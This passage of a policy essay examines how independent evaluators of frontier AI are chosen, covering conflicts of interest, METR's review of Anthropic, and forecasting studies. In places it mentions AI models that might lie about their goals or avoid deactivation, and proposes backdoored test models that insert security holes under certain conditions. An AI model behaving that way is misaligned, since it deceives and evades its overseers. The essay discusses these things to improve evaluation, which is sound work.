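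The UK government's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test models by agreement with the developers. Neither has had legal power to block a release. The European Union's AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts, which can alert the European Commission that a model poses a serious risk. The Commission can then investigate, and it can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

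### What the written rules ask for

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise in assessing frontier models, including knowledge of how tests can go wrong. They also need independence, which rules out owning shares in Anthropic or depending on it financially or operationally. An evaluator could meet both requirements whether they expect AI to end in catastrophe or think the idea is absurd.

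METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from them. Its test for staff conflicts of interest, quoted in Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), is whether a reasonable outsider who read a full account of the conflict would trust the assessment materially less. Apollo Research, by contrast, argued in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work, as they are in more established industries.

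The government bodies mostly rely on general employment rules. British law requires the civil service to hire on merit through open competition, and the civil service code requires staff to be objective and impartial. A US criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. The EU panel has the most specific criteria. Its members must have expertise in AI, be independent of every AI provider, and be able to work "diligently, accurately and objectively". They must also publish a declaration of their interests.

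| | Expertise | Money | Closest thing to a rule on opinion | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's leaders and safety staff | Employer decides | Many own shares | Employer decides | Can stop it |
| METR and Apollo | Developers look for it | METR refuses company money; Apollo favors payment | METR's test of outsiders' trust | Advise and publish |
| UK AI Security Institute | Merit | Civil service conflict rules | Duty of impartiality | Advises |
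| US CAISI | Federal hiring rules | Criminal law on financial conflicts | Duty of impartiality | Advises |
| EU scientific panel | Expertise in AI | Independence from AI providers | Ability to work objectively | Can alert the Commission, which can restrict a model |

A duty of impartiality governs how reviewers behave once hired, but it gives the person hiring them no way to tell a fair-minded skeptic from a stubborn one. Neither does the EU's requirement of objectivity, which the AI Act does not define.

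Evaluators have also written their own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. It belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies several gaps in the standard. AEF-1 covers whether evaluation staff work for the developer at the same time, but not whether they recently left it or are discussing a job there. Tom Cunningham, for example, moved from OpenAI to METR and then contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous four years.

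The standard also doesn't forbid a rival developer from controlling an evaluator, although the evaluator must disclose any shares a rival holds in it. In 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and in November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its assessors. Bak-Coleman points out that nothing published shows whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. It's hard to guess which way such a tie would bias a review. In the early studies of FDA committees, members with ties to a competitor leaned, if anything, toward approval.

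Evaluators could close most of these gaps with a longer questionnaire. But the questions would still be about jobs, shares and relatives, so they would reveal a reviewer's prior attitude only when it coincided with one of these.

### Objections to a worried expert

The clearest dispute about attitude concerned Paul Christiano, a researcher whom the US government appointed in April 2024 as head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. A month earlier, the news site VentureBeat had reported that some staff at the institute's parent agency were threatening to resign over the expected appointment because they feared his ties to effective altruism would compromise the agency's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members consider AI a leading threat to humanity.

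Christiano had published his views as numbers, which made them unusually easy to establish. In 2023 he estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of very powerful AI. These were opinions about the technology in general, and he hadn't prejudged any model that the institute would test. He could therefore probably have stayed even under the strict legal test for removing a nuclear commissioner.

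Christiano's defenders replied that hardly anyone was better qualified. He had helped invent a method of training AI on human feedback that made chatbots such as ChatGPT practical, and he had founded the research group from which METR emerged. His starting belief could lower his threshold for calling a model dangerous, as the objectors said, but his skill would matter more because the institute's job was to design and run tests, and it had no power to block anything.

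In a similar case in June 2023, the British government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the task force that became the AI Security Institute. He had invested in Anthropic, and two months earlier he had published an essay calling for a slower race toward "God-like AI". He agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built advanced AI models, but nobody required him to change his views. Critics complained that people close to effective altruism were steering the government's attention toward distant catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing.

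Both governments later changed their institutes' purposes, which affects who applies. In February 2025, Britain replaced "Safety" in its institute's name with "Security" and said the institute would not deal with freedom of speech. That June, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave CAISI its present name and said people had for too long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Neither change involved screening anyone for their opinions, but a researcher mainly worried about biased algorithms or losing control of AI might reasonably have looked for work elsewhere.

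### One community, two complaints

By 2026, critics had turned their attention to private evaluators. The news site Axios reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that people at METR were criticized for being close to both effective altruism and the companies they would police. For example, Christiano, who is married to one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI's systems and the AI company Hugging Face, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in 2026. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended.

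METR's staff would tend to reject too many safe systems if they share effective altruists' fears, and to approve too many dangerous ones if they are loyal to friends at Anthropic. The two complaints could be true of different people, or of the same person at different times, but the biases wouldn't necessarily cancel out. An evaluator might be too worried about AI in general and too trusting of a company whose employees share those worries.

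Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, supported the group from which METR grew. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also doubts that an organization with about 35 employees could keep track of a company with thousands, and notes that Anthropic could end the arrangement.

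Defenders of the evaluators reply that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field, and that people from leading developers are well suited to judge what models can do. This is plausible, and Li's study of grant reviewers found the same connection between closeness and knowledge. But the shortage of skilled people is partly a result of past choices, because someone who has never worked near a frontier developer has had little chance to learn how its systems fail.

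Officials and companies have proposed choosing reviewers from outside the AI safety community. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture alongside METR. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models, and a former adviser to President Trump proposed the programmer John Carmack. Rival developers would have conflicts of interest, and a consulting firm may want to sell other services to the company it assesses. Outsiders may still notice different problems. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Axios that many evaluations don't measure how often models create software vulnerabilities, or how much their answers vary with the wording of a request.

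### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's work on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research shows what reviewers from this community can establish. Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for dramatic acceleration, because AI that quickly improves AI could leave less time to deal with its dangers.

METR had already criticized Anthropic on this subject in May 2026, when it found that the relevant part of the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, the way it framed its questions, and people's poor record of estimating how much AI helps them.

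Anthropic gave METR much more access for the next review. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used free credit from Anthropic, mostly to analyze the data.

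METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators said a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. Their main measurement, based on an index combining many test scores, was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

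Access to scores from Anthropic's unreleased models changed what METR could find. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that someone who looked only at released models could argue that ability had jumped once and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models' scores made that argument much harder to maintain.

Access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private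 report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The dispute was over whether those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, which the evaluators found plausible. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR had no power to require this disclosure, and the timing doesn't prove that its review led to it.

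### What the public could check

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had redacted material, and describe the important kinds of evidence that were missing.

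Readers therefore know roughly how much they can't see, but they can't repeat METR's reasoning. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The experiments on jurors and scientists suggest that a reviewer's attitude has the most influence when evidence is ambiguous, and the public has to rely on METR's judgment of this evidence.

The terms had been worse a few weeks earlier. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the three reviewers kept all their conclusions.

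A developer's veto over publication can do harm even if it doesn't affect reviewers' verdicts. In the worked example, a rejection by the neutral reviewer raises the probability that a system is dangerous from 10% to 27%. If a developer has half of its systems reviewed and suppresses every rejection, the public can still infer a rejection from silence, provided it knows which systems were reviewed. If it doesn't know, silence raises the probability only to 14%. The right to announce that a review is taking place can therefore be almost as valuable as the right to publish the result.

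METR's conclusion seems to have gone against what its staff expected, which makes it more credible. Mowshowitz reports that the team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a member of METR's technical staff, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Evaluators could routinely publish their staff's predictions before seeing a company's data, so that outsiders could check whether a conclusion went against them.

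The assessment also illustrates the gap in the AEF-1 standard. According to Bak-Coleman, who cites METR's disclosures, one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the work. The answer to the standard's question about simultaneous employment was still "no". METR criticized the company's August report even though the tie would be expected to encourage leniency. That is mildly reassuring about this review, although nobody can know whether the criticism would have been stronger without the tie.

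### OpenAI's narrower invitation

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would get the same kind of access as employees. In November the company announced a first group of METR, Apollo, Goodfire and the research organization Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had already asked for time to fix any problems before assessors publish them.

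Many researchers told NPR that OpenAI's program fell far short of what had been promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but agreed that they hadn't received employee-level access. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at the company (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), while Transluce describes a six-week stay in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

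In all these arrangements, the company under review picks its reviewers. Some authors similarly suggest referees for their own journal papers, and those referees tend to be more lenient. To their credit, AI developers have so far invited some organizations that criticize them. But developers could stop inviting these critics, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be careful about what it publishes.

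### Who would review under the US bills

Of the three bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators, and the other two would use independent verification organizations. This choice affects which conflicts of interest the law would cover. If the government evaluators were ordinary federal employees, the criminal law on financial conflicts would apply to them. It covers the interests of an employee's spouse and of any organization with which the employee is negotiating a job, so an evaluator in job talks with Anthropic would ordinarily have to stop reviewing Anthropic. Ethics rules would also generally bar evaluators from cases involving a developer they had left within the past year, unless the agency gave permission.

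Staff of private verification organizations wouldn't automatically face these restrictions. Whether they did would depend largely on how the regulator defined independence, and it might be tempted to adopt a standard that evaluators had already written, such as AEF-1. But private organizations could probably hire faster and pay more than the government. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those of the top AI companies.

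Making reviewers government employees addresses their conflicts of interest much better than it addresses their attitudes. The balance rule that caused trouble for Kennedy's vaccine committee doesn't cover government evaluators, and it probably wouldn't cover a verification company either. A regulator could staff either group with people who all think alike. Developers could do the same when they choose the external auditors that the White House has told them to hire.

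### Why one scale doesn't fit AI

An official who wanted to screen AI reviewers by attitude would first have to decide what to measure, because the same person can be both an enthusiast and a skeptic. People often fear an AI system because they think it will work well, whereas in drug review, someone who thinks a medicine works well usually wants it approved. METR's mission statement describes AI's potential for "both enormous good and enormous harm", and the largest group in Bao and colleagues' survey took a similar view.

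A questionnaire that ran from enthusiast to skeptic would put a neutral reviewer in the middle, along with someone who thinks AI could cure most diseases and could also kill millions of people. The second reviewer will think that false rejections and false approvals are both very harmful. Suppose this reviewer considers each error ten times as harmful as the neutral reviewer does in the worked example. The ratio between the two harms is unchanged, so the formula gives both reviewers the same best threshold, and they would cast the same votes on the same evidence.

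The two reviewers would disagree about how much testing is worthwhile. In the example, raising a reviewer's discernment from 1.5 to 2.5 through better tests reduced the expected loss by about 0.22 per system. For the reviewer with the higher stakes, the same improvement is worth 2.2. That reviewer would accept a long delay to get better evidence, while the other might think the delay was a waste of money.

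People's beliefs about the pace of AI progress are also separate from their feelings about it. METR's staff worry about losing control of AI, yet the team apparently expected little acceleration at Anthropic. A panel chosen for its fear of AI might therefore have included people who started out doubtful about the question it had to answer. Conversely, an engineer may expect AI to automate research within a year and be delighted about it.

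Trust in the developer also affects how reviewers read evidence. Two reviewers may both think a catastrophe is 10% likely, but one may believe a company's account of its own tests while the other wants to see the raw data. Friendships and former jobs probably influence this trust more than they influence beliefs about AI in general.

Researchers move between developers and evaluators, so their careers are a poor guide to any of these attitudes. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for METR may have lost confidence in the company or may still admire it. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight, has worked for OpenAI, a university research center and a charity that funds AI safety. Bak-Coleman cites this career as evidence of a revolving door, but someone disappointed by the industry could equally have followed the same path. An official can't determine Hedley's attitude from his résumé.

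## Whether views on AI risk predict good judgment about AI

Even if an official knew every candidate's exact views on AI, screening by attitude would improve decisions only if people with one attitude judge AI better than others do. Forecasts are the most direct test of this so far, because they eventually turn out right or wrong.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included specialists in threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and *superforecasters*, generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They answered questions about the next few years and also estimated the chance of catastrophes by 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential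 risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months of discussion neither group had changed the other's views much.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they had given to results that AI systems went on to achieve, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

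| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists were more worried about AI and also less wrong about its progress, but this may not mean that worried people understand AI better. The superforecasters did better on green technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Expecting slow change seems to have made the superforecasters less accurate on AI and more accurate on hydrogen. Over all the resolved questions, the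 two groups were about equally accurate.

The institute also checked whether people whose short-run forecasts were accurate were more or less worried about the long run. The correlations were all close to zero. This is the best available evidence on whether worry about AI goes with good judgment, and it suggests that an official can't infer one from the other. However, the accuracy scores combine AI with subjects such as bioweapons and carbon capture, so a link that exists only for AI could be missed. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

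Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will soon prove them wrong. The forecasts could also be coherent, since someone may expect today's systems to be harmless and those of 2060 to be lethal. Either way, the finding is mildly reassuring for an official considering a worried reviewer, because a release decision concerns a system that already exists. But if the danger is a rare catastrophe, the reviewer may go for years without learning whether a decision was right.

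Combining forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing between the groups would have. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, while the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. An official with several qualified reviewers may gain more from collecting their separate estimates than from deciding which camp to trust.

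### Changing views since 2025

The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy experts, technical staff at AI companies and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines superforecasters as people who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, or who performed very well on a public forecasting site.

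In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reported that superforecasters had come to expect slightly faster AI progress than experts did. From April 20 to May 11, it surveyed both groups on when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. For AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost, the medians were 2047 and 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

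Both groups may have underestimated AI again. When the survey began, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this figure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

Superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society more than experts had since the previous summer. An agency that recorded its reviewers' attitudes only once could, years later, be balancing a panel by views its members no longer held. The superforecasters expected rapid progress, but about 70% of them thought AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 58% of experts.

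### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were concerned that AI would cause an existential catastrophe and 11 who doubted it. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The institute calls the doubters "skeptics", but they were skeptical of the danger rather than of AI's safety. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) discusses the project.

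Nine of the doubters were superforecasters, while all the concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other people in the effective altruism community. The groups therefore differed in background as well as attitude, so if one turned out to judge AI better, its attitude might not be the reason.

Participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median doubter spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and risen from 0.1% to 0.12% among doubters. Some of that small change had little to do with the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers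 and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone didn't explain their disagreement. The disagreement also wasn't mainly about the near future. Participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that AI systems had certain abilities to act on their own, such as avoiding deactivation, but participants' estimates implied that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap.

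Most of the remaining disagreement was about the longer term: how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Doubters tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Concerned participants noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Test results for a single AI system are unlikely to settle this disagreement.

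People with such different beliefs can still reach the same decision. One doubter wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance. By the earlier comparison of expected harm, a reviewer who has no other evidence and thinks a system is dangerous with probability *p* should reject it if a false approval is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as a false rejection. That threshold is 4 times for a reviewer who starts at 20% and about 830 times for one who starts at 0.12%. If a false approval could kill most of humanity, both might well reject the system. These figures are only illustrative, because the participants were estimating the danger from AI in general, not from one system.

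Some disagreement among AI experts may come from lack of knowledge. In Field's survey, the least worried experts were the least familiar with ideas from safety research. But the doubters in the institute's project had studied the arguments for weeks and still thought a catastrophe very unlikely, so teaching reviewers the safety literature may not change their minds. Knowing that literature also doesn't prove good judgment, since people who fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

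### Checking an AI's answers

Safety reviewers have to evaluate evidence as well as make forecasts, and some of that evidence comes from the AI system itself. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how well people check an AI's answers when they know it is usually right. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 difficult two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

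Participants first estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer and revised their estimates, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, and gave a final estimate. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received the model's suggestions for checking its answer.

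The participants with suggestions got 73% of the questions right, and those without got 74%. After about 16 hours of research each, they did no better than if they had accepted every answer the model gave. In a smaller experiment with an older model, people who could chat with the AI got 69% right, while the AI alone got 75%. People who also read arguments for both answers got 73%, which is only weak evidence that reading both sides helps.

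Participants' research made them more confident in the model's answers on average, even when the answers were wrong. Many seem to have treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation, which is reasonable up to a point. Suppose a participant starts out 75% sure that each answer is right, and would find contrary evidence for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Finding none should raise their confidence to 83%, and finding some should lower it to 27%. Their average confidence in the wrong answers should therefore fall to about 60%.

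People who correctly judge the strength of their evidence should, on average, become less confident in wrong answers. The participants became more confident, which suggests that they misread the evidence rather than made sensible use of a prior belief. But the model gave only 12 wrong answers, and those questions may have been unusually misleading. The research also had some value, since confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

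Recchia and colleagues worry that something similar could happen in safety reviews. An evaluator deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its goals may lean toward believing it, because the model is usually right about other things and the evaluator's institution would like good news. The analysis can't show whether reviewers who distrust AI would check better, because it adjusted for participants' legal and medical experience but not their attitude to AI. Someone who distrusted the model would also have rejected many of its correct answers.

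### Judging safety research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether people and AI models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher clearly preferred one to the other. Other researchers' scores matched that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

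The 77% figure makes the researchers look more consistent than they were. Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Without this filter, researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion. All ten researchers came from an AI safety fellowship or an AI safety research center, so they probably had fairly similar views of AI risk. Screening them for concern about AI would have done little to make their judgments more consistent.

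The recorded discussions help explain why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize or how future AI systems would behave. In another 21%, they disagreed about what makes a proposal valuable. But in 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A reviewer's attitude to AI could easily affect their expectations and values, but an agency can reduce misreading and ignorance of earlier work without asking reviewers for their views on AI.

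Discussion seemed to help only with judgments researchers felt confident about. Among these, agreement with researchers outside the discussion rose from 59% to 68%, although each figure is based on only about 70 comparisons. Across all judgments, agreement was 49% after discussion, no better than before. An agency could therefore ask reviewers how confident they are in each judgment and give less weight to those they are less sure of.

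People can agree with experts and still be wrong. *TasteVal* (2026) instead has people and AI models attempt the same research tasks. The human competitors were 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They had fixed limits on time and computing power and used an AI model to write their code. At least two of them attempted each task, and the best attempt set the human standard. An agency could likewise score candidate reviewers on the work they produce rather than on how often they agree with established experts.

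### Measuring discernment directly

None of these studies asked people to decide whether a particular AI system was safe. Someone who predicts benchmark scores well may still miss a flaw in a safety test, and a researcher who agrees with colleagues may share their mistakes.

Even so, asking people to choose between two options is a useful way to measure discernment. If reviewers know that one of two systems is dangerous and have to say which, they can't approve both or reject both, so their threshold doesn't affect the score. In the model from the start, the probability of choosing correctly is

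P(correct) = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The enthusiast, neutral and skeptic in the worked example all have a *d* of 1.5, so they would all choose correctly 86% of the time, even though they vote very differently on single systems. A reviewer with a *d* of 2.5 would choose correctly 96% of the time.

An agency could give candidates a test like this and hire those who do best, whatever they think of AI. It wouldn't have to decide what counts as a neutral view, and it could keep an excellent reviewer with strong opinions. It would still have to set a threshold for approval, and it would need test cases with known answers, which forecasts of distant catastrophes and experts' preferences can't provide.

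### A test with planted faults

Safety researchers already build "model organisms", AI models made to misbehave in a particular way, as Baig and colleagues explain. An agency could use them to test whether reviewers' attitudes affect their judgment. It could prepare pairs of models that are as similar as possible, except that one in each pair has a planted fault, such as inserting security holes into code under certain conditions.

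The agency would recruit qualified reviewers with a wide range of views and privately record those views several weeks beforehand. It should ask separately about AI's benefits, its dangers, the pace of progress and trust in developers. It should also ask for a low and a high estimate of the probability of disaster, because a single number would not distinguish reviewers who are confident that the risk is about 10% from those who have little idea. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six.

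Each reviewer would then examine a random selection of faulty and clean models, with the same access and the same number of hours, without knowing who built them. For each model, the reviewer would estimate the probability of a serious fault, vote to approve or reject it, and describe the evidence. The agency could calculate discernment from the votes:

*d* = z(share of faulty models rejected) − z(share of clean models rejected),

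where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. In the worked example, the enthusiast rejects 35.2% of dangerous systems and 3.0% of safe ones, while the skeptic rejects 97.4% and 67.2%. Both have a *d* of 1.5, so the formula correctly shows that they differ only in their thresholds.

The agency could tell a random half of the reviewers what share of the models was faulty and how bad each kind of error would be. If enthusiasts and skeptics in this half voted alike, instructions would be a simpler remedy than screening. But if enthusiasts still missed faults that equally experienced skeptics found, without rejecting fewer clean models, the agency would have good reason to consider attitude when choosing reviewers.

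The test would have to be fairly large. Suppose one group has a *d* of 1.5 and another has a *d* of 1.0, a difference that would raise the neutral reviewer's expected loss from 0.41 to 0.56. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need to review about 230 faulty models and 230 clean ones. That is 46 reviewers per group if each completes ten reviews, and more if their thresholds are extreme or some reviewers are much better than others. At a day per review, the two groups together would need about 920 working days. This is a lot for a small nonprofit but manageable for a government or a large AI company.

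Reviewers who know that some models have planted faults may search harder than they would in ordinary work. A "clean" model may have a real fault that its builders missed, so someone would have to investigate unexpected objections before counting them as false rejections. The organizers can plant only faults they have thought of and know how to build. If skeptics are mainly worried about dangers that appear only in more capable systems, they might do no better than enthusiasts on this test and still be right about those dangers.
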